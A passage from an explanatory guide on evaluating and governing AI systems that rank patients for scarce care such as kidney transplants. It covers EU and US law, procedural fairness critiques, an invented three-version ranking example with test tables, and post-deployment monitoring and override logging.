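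The reasons given for a decision can be true and still be bad reasons. Most of the papers that rated reasoning relied on human judges, who may reward fluent prose. Snoswell and colleagues propose instead to divide a justification into steps, such as identifying the relevant facts and linking them to reasons, and to compare each step with the work of human experts. A reviewer of B's case could then see whether the system overlooked the wait or noticed it and gave it little weight.

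Where the choice matters most, an operator can avoid much of the problem by using the language model only to extract the waiting time and prognosis from each file, and using a published formula to rank the patients. Staff can check the extracted facts against the file, and the formula supplies the reason for the ranking.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act classifies "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" as high-risk. Providers of such systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and build in automatic logs and human oversight. A hospital that uses one must keep the logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee the system. Public hospitals, and private ones that provide public services, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use.

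Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. An evaluator should take the date from the consolidated text, because many guides still give the original date.

The category doesn't cover every system that rations care. Software that ranks patients for kidney transplants isn't obviously emergency triage, though it may count as high-risk for another reason, such as being a medical device or a tool public authorities use to decide who is eligible for health services. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, so it doesn't cover a triage aid for combat medics.

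The Act is strong on enforcement but weaker on Daniels and Sabin's other conditions. People significantly harmed by a high-risk system's output can ask the hospital for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. They can also complain to a regulator about breaches of the Act. But the Act itself gives B no right to have the kidney decision reconsidered, and it has no test of whether patients would accept waiting time or age as a relevant reason. EU data protection law lets people contest some decisions that software makes alone, but that right may not apply if a doctor genuinely reviews the ranking before acting on it.

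In the United States, disability law already applies to hospitals whether a person or a program ranks patients. A 2024 federal rule made this explicit by requiring health providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce discrimination from the decision tools they use.

### When a fair procedure gives an unjust result

A committee can publish its rules, give relevant reasons, hear appeals, submit to inspection and still treat someone unjustly. In *If You're a Rawlsian, How Come You're So Close to Utilitarianism and Intuitionism*, Badano (2017) argues that the weakness lies in the relevance condition. Almost any consideration is somewhat relevant to spending health money well, so organisations accept long lists of criteria with no principle for weighing them. They then weigh the criteria by intuition, and since nobody can fully explain an intuition, habit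 and vested interests can shape the outcome unnoticed. Badano also objects that the framework lets small benefits for many people repeatedly override the interests of a few who are badly off.

The lung dispute fits the first part of this criticism. Hardly anyone denies that distance is relevant, since lungs deteriorate in transit. People disagree about whether efficiency should make up 10% or 15% of the score, and the relevance condition gives no basis for choosing between those weights.

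Defenders of the framework can reply that revision and appeal are part of the procedure, so an unjust rule can be corrected. This worked within weeks for the ventilator complaints. But the liver score shows that it depends on those who lose being able to discover the pattern, living long enough to object, and having an organisation that listens. Someone therefore also has to check routinely who is losing, without waiting for a complaint. Even then, a correction mostly helps future patients, because an appeal won after a week usually comes too late for the ventilator patient who made it.

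Some results are also unacceptable no matter how good the procedure is. *Justice and procedure* (Rid, 2009) asks whether Daniels's conditions make decisions fair and answers "not a clear yes". Rid thinks the framework is best understood as "constrained pure procedural justice". In pure procedural justice, as in a properly run lottery, the result is fair because the procedure was, and there is no separate standard for judging it. The constraints rule out results that no procedure can make fair. Daniels and Sabin themselves accept one such constraint, that decisions must not discriminate. If Alabama had debated its 2010 plan in public, published its reasons and set up an appeals panel, excluding people for intellectual disability would still have been discrimination.

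## Combining the tests into a verdict

These tests produce scores that measure different things and may conflict. The evaluator first applies the tests that can rule a system out, then compares the systems that remain. The example below and its numbers are invented.

### An invented kidney-ranking system

A US transplant network wants software that ranks patients by years of life gained plus a credit for each year of waiting. The network's board has approved two ways of setting the credit. One fixes it at three years of life per year of waiting. The other takes whatever credit best fits the choices of a panel of 200 local residents, which turns out to be one. The supplier delivers three versions:

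- The *board version* uses a credit of 3.
- The *panel version* uses a credit of 1, and the supplier also trained it on the panel's answers.
- The *supplier version* uses a credit of 1.5, which the supplier chose itself.

The tests of consistency, agreement and fidelity use 200 close cases. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the panel split 65 to 35 on every case. Figures in brackets are upper bounds at 95% confidence.

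| Test | Limit | People | Panel version | Board version | Supplier version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap between predicted and observed survival, in points | 5 | – | 2 (3) | 3 (4) | 3 (4) |
| Dominance errors in 1,000 pairs | 1% | 1% | 0% (0.3%) | 0.2% (0.6%) | 0% (0.3%) |
| Net share of 4,000 pairs lost when only the home address changes from local to distant | 1% | 8% | 6.0% (6.8%) | 0.2% (0.7%) | 0.3% (0.8%) |
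| Board approved the weights | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | No |
| Repeat consistency | – | 88% | 96% | 98% | 97% |
| Majority agreement | – | 65% | 88% | 55% | 76% |
| Total variation distance | – | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Fidelity to declared weights | – | – | 92% | 96% | 97% |
| Deferral rate on divided cases minus rate on agreed cases, in points | – | – | 70 | 50 | 55 |
| Procedural conditions met | – | – | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

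The "People" column gives the human baseline. A typical panel member sides with the majority 65% of the time, and the distance between two random halves of the panel is about 0.05. On procedure, the panel version fails the relevance condition because a patient's address affects its choices. The supplier version fails the revision and appeal condition because nobody at the network can change the supplier's credit.

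### Checks that can fail a system

The first four rows have limits, and a version that misses one can't go into use as it stands. Lonkar (2026) developed this method in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* for software that reads invoices and bank statements. The people responsible for the work set the limits before they see any results, and the evaluator compares each limit with the upper bound instead of the measured rate.

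A system with no errors in *n* independent cases could still have a true error rate of up to about 3/*n*, so the panel version, which made no errors on 1,000 dominance pairs, has an upper bound of 0.3%. With five errors, its measured rate would be only 0.5%, but the upper bound would be just over 1% and the version would fail. Pairs copied from one template provide less evidence than this formula assumes. Lonkar also warns that several separate 95% bounds don't give 95% confidence overall. Dividing the 5% risk among the three numerical checks, one of the remedies he suggests, would not change any result here.

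The dominance limit of 1% is close to the rate at which people reversed their own choices on clear kidney pairs. Other limits depend on how the network will use the system. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from an international forum of medical device regulators, lists factors that affect whether performance is good enough. These factors include how serious the condition is, whether a later step could catch an error, and whether the output triggers an action automatically. Software that sends out kidney offers by itself therefore needs stricter limits than software whose rankings a committee reviews.

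The board version passes all four checks. The panel version fails the address check, and the supplier version has to wait until someone with authority approves its weights. A network could also set minimums for the later tests, such as 90% fidelity or all four procedural conditions, as long as it did so in advance.

Lonkar notes that a system that fails a limit may still be useful if people review its output. Review could work for a system with slightly poor calibration, but it is a weak remedy for the panel version because reviewers would start from a list that already ranks local patients too high.

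### Why an average misleads

Suppose the network converts each numerical result to a score out of 100 and averages the scores. An error rate of 6% becomes 94, a distance of 0.35 becomes 65, and three conditions out of four become 75. The averages are 86 for the panel version, 84 for the supplier version and 83 for the board version. The panel version therefore ranks first despite failing the address check, while the board version ranks last even though it is the only one that passes every check.

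The address fault lowers the panel version's score by only 6 points on one of nine tests, while it leads the board version by 33 points on majority agreement. The board version would overtake it only if the address test counted more than six times as much as each other test. Changing the weights can't solve the problem in general. Lonkar proves that for any weighted average of two or more scores, one system can have the higher average and still be worse on the score that matters most.

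Judging each version by its worst score doesn't help either. *Position* (2026), which argues that evaluation scores go out of date, says evaluators should state how they combine scores and treats the minimum as the most cautious method. Here the lowest scores are 65 for the panel version, 55 for the supplier version and 50 for the board version, so the panel version again ranks first. Its 94 on the address test looks good compared with the others, but it means 6% of patients in the test lost a kidney because of where they lived.

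*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) separates two questions that an average conflates: whether a point on one test amounts to the same improvement as a point on another, and whether a gain on one test may make up for a failure on another. Even if agreement and address bias could be measured in the same unit, pleasing more residents would not compensate a patient who was denied a kidney because of her address.

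### A consistent system that most residents disagree with

The board version gives its usual answer 98% of the time but sides with the panel's majority in only 55% of close cases, less often than a typical panel member does. The system varies too little for random variation to explain this, so the evaluator reads the 90 cases in which it went against the majority. In 84 of them, it chose the patient who had waited longer, and lowering the credit from 3 to 1 would have reversed the choice. Most of the disagreement comes from a weight the board chose deliberately. If the cases had shown no such pattern, the evaluator would have suspected the system was misreading files.

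The evaluator also asks 100 patients on the waiting list, and the board version sides with their majority in 74% of the cases. The evaluator can conclude that the system applies a stable policy that many residents would reject and many waiting patients would accept. The results don't establish which group is right. The board has to decide whether to keep the credit of 3 and, if it does, explain to residents why.

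### Agreement with an unlawful preference

The panel version has the highest agreement score partly because it learned the residents' preference for local patients. The federal rule quoted by OPTN (2019) prohibits basing allocation policies on a candidate's "place of residence or place of listing" except where the rule's other requirements demand it. Distance can still matter if a long journey would damage the kidney, so the address test keeps the journey time the same and changes only where the patient lives.

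The evaluator can conclude that the system reproduces a preference that the rule appears to forbid. The 88% agreement score is accurate, but it does not justify the preference and should always be reported with the address result. The supplier could remove addresses from the panel's cases and retrain the system. If agreement then fell to 80%, about eight points of the original score probably depended on address. The evaluator would need to repeat the swap test with the listing hospital and any other field that reveals where someone lives.

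The network's lawyers and its federal regulator have to decide whether any use of location falls within the exception. No majority of residents can authorise it.

### Faithful to weights nobody approved

The supplier version follows its declared credit of 1.5 in 97% of cases, the best fidelity score of the three. The evaluator can conclude that the software does what its settings specify. But a supplier's engineer chose the setting, and nobody with authority over the waiting list agreed to it.

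An approved weight leaves records that an evaluator can look for. OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Update, Summer 2024* (2024) traces its goals to a September 2023 resolution in which the board told the kidney and pancreas committees to reduce both organ waste and out-of-sequence allocation. The kidney committee's paper set out revised goals and weights and was open to public comment for eight weeks.

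Without such records, it can be hard to establish later who was responsible. Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed* reports on a proposed class action against the United Network for Organ Sharing, the non-profit that has long helped run the US transplant system. The plaintiffs claim that it prolonged Black patients' waits by encouraging hospitals to use the race-based kidney equation. The organisation replies that its policy was "silent" on how hospitals should calculate the scores.

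The board could still approve the credit of 1.5. The supplier version would then meet the four limits, and the evaluator could compare it with the board version on the same 200 cases. Suppose the two choose different patients in 58 cases, and the supplier version matches the panel's majority in 50 of these and the board version in 8. The supplier version then leads on agreement by 21 points, with a 95% interval of about 14 to 28. In nearly all 58 cases, one patient has waited longer and the other would gain more years. The evaluator should give the board those cases instead of declaring a winner, because choosing between the versions means deciding how much waiting should count.

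### What the report should contain

A reader of the evaluation needs to know whose values and judgements its numbers depend on. *Position* recommends that every score carry its scope, its date and the period for which it is valid. Lonkar adds that evaluators should count failed and malformed outputs instead of quietly dropping them. A report on the invented board version could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
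|---|---|
| System | Board version, with model, settings and instructions attached. Results expire after 12 months or at any change |
| Who set the values | The board approved the credit of 3 and set the limits before testing. Minutes attached |
| Reference groups | 200 local residents and 100 patients on the waiting list. Both groups were volunteers |
| Human baseline | Residents repeat their own answer 88% of the time and side with their majority 65% of the time |
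| Uncertainty | Agreement with residents 55% (95% interval 48–62%). Dominance errors 0.2% (upper bound 0.6%) |
| Failed outputs | 3 of 200 close cases needed a second run |
| Differences from residents | 90 of 200 cases, 84 of them because of the credit for waiting |
| Differences from waiting patients | 52 of 200 cases, mostly where the system chose the patient with more years to gain |
| Example | A would gain 15 years and has waited one. B would gain 5 and has waited six. The system chooses B, as do 70% of waiting patients, but 65% of residents choose A |
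| Result | Within all four limits. The board must decide whether to keep the credit of 3 |

The example lets a board member who has never heard of total variation distance see what the policy does to two patients.

### Rerunning the tests after approval

Approval applies to the version the evaluator tested, but software, patients and opinions all change. Many developers have no plan for monitoring these changes after release. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found a monitoring plan for only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration.

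Regulators are moving towards continuous checks. In September 2026 a British commission recommended that new medical AI models start under close supervision and receive fuller authorisation based on their performance in real use. According to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the commission also wants devices monitored throughout their working lives. The government has not yet formally responded.

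*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) assigns developers to watch for changes in the system's behaviour, and the organisations that use the system to check that it is safe in their own workflow. IMDRF places the legal duty on the manufacturer but accepts that manufacturers depend on hospitals for much of the data. It recommends logging inputs, outputs, model versions and user actions, and being able to return to an earlier version. The transplant network's contract should therefore require the supplier to announce every change in advance.

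The evaluator should rerun the full set of tests after any change of model, instructions or reasoning setting, since each can shift a language model's default priorities. Average scores can stay the same despite such a shift. If an update reverses 12 choices in the majority's favour and 12 against it, agreement stays at 55% even though 24 of the 200 cases now have a different winner. The evaluator should therefore list every reversed case.

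*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes a hospital AI tool built into electronic health records. Its developers ran controlled tests before each change, and its median quality score rose by about 11 percentage points over seven versions. The share of clinicians' feedback that reported errors fell from 78.6% to 30.0% in three months, though this may partly be because clinicians learned which tasks not to give it. Changes to simple formulas need the same care. When OPTN changed the kidney donor score in October 2024, it planned to compare a full year of data from before and after the change (OPTN, 2025).

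The reference group's answers can also change over time. In the study of 404 people who repeated kidney allocation choices, Keswani and colleagues found that models trained on people with unstable preferences became less accurate at predicting their answers over time. A fall in agreement may therefore mean that members of the reference group have changed their minds, so the evaluator should ask them about some of the old cases again before attributing the fall to the system.

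### Logging overrides and appeals

A good ranking affects patients only if staff use it. US transplant practice has increasingly departed from the ranked list. About 1 in 45 transplanted organs of all kinds was allocated out of sequence in 2018 and nearly 1 in 5 in 2024, according to *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile*. Of the deceased-donor kidneys transplanted in 2024, 4,595 (22.6%) were allocated out of sequence, according to *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort*. Even a flawless ranking would have determined the recipients of at most about 77% of those kidneys.

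Some of these departures save organs that would otherwise go unused, but they don't benefit all patients equally. HCPLive's *Is Expedited Kidney Donation Necessary or Effective* discusses a comparison of pairs of patients who each received a kidney from the same donor, one in sequence and one out of sequence. The out-of-sequence recipients were more often privately insured, better educated and transplanted before they needed dialysis. A log should therefore record the reason for each override, who gained and who was passed over. The evaluator can then run the group comparisons on the final decisions as well as on the system's rankings.

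Publishing the totals lets outsiders see whether overrides are increasing. In August 2025, the US health department launched a public dashboard that showed an out-of-sequence share of 15.2% for June 2025, down from 19% in 2024, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*.

Appeals belong in the same log, and someone has to read it regularly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) recommends that senior clinicians and safety teams review clusters of overrides every week or month, and immediately after an incident or software update. If ten doctors override the board version for patients with the same rare condition, the system is probably missing something about that condition.

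### Whether staff simply follow the system

A low override rate could mean that the rankings are good or that staff have stopped examining them. Only four of the 50 studies in *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* reported override rates, which ranged from 12% to 38%.

Following an AI system's advice often helps. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images and then saw an AI recommendation. When it differed from their diagnosis, they accepted it 79.2% of the time. Across 1,300 assessments, AI support led them to correct 384 errors and abandon 46 correct diagnoses. Professors accepted the AI's recommendations less often than senior trainees did (65.8% against 84.0%).

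The danger is that staff will follow the system when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong, so the experiment doesn't measure how often staff go wrong in ordinary use. Explanations may not protect them. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a biased AI system reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and explanations shown on the images made no significant difference.

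All these experiments had correct answers, but a committee choosing between A and B has none, so a member who gives in to the system's ranking may never find out that it changed the decision. To measure the system's influence, the network can ask staff to record their own choice in a sample of cases before they see the system's. Suppose they differ from the system in 100 cases and switch to its choice in 80 of them. In some of those 80, they may have noticed a fact they had missed, and in others they may simply have deferred.

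A training exercise can help separate the two explanations. The network gives staff 40 invented cases in which the displayed ranking puts a dominated patient first. If they accept 12 of these rankings, they are missing 30% of errors that nobody could defend, and their approval of close cases provides little assurance. *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement* recommends breaking override rates down by specialty, ward and seniority, which would help identify who needs training. The network could also hide the ranking until staff record their own choice, which would take some time, and then repeat the exercise to see whether they catch more errors.
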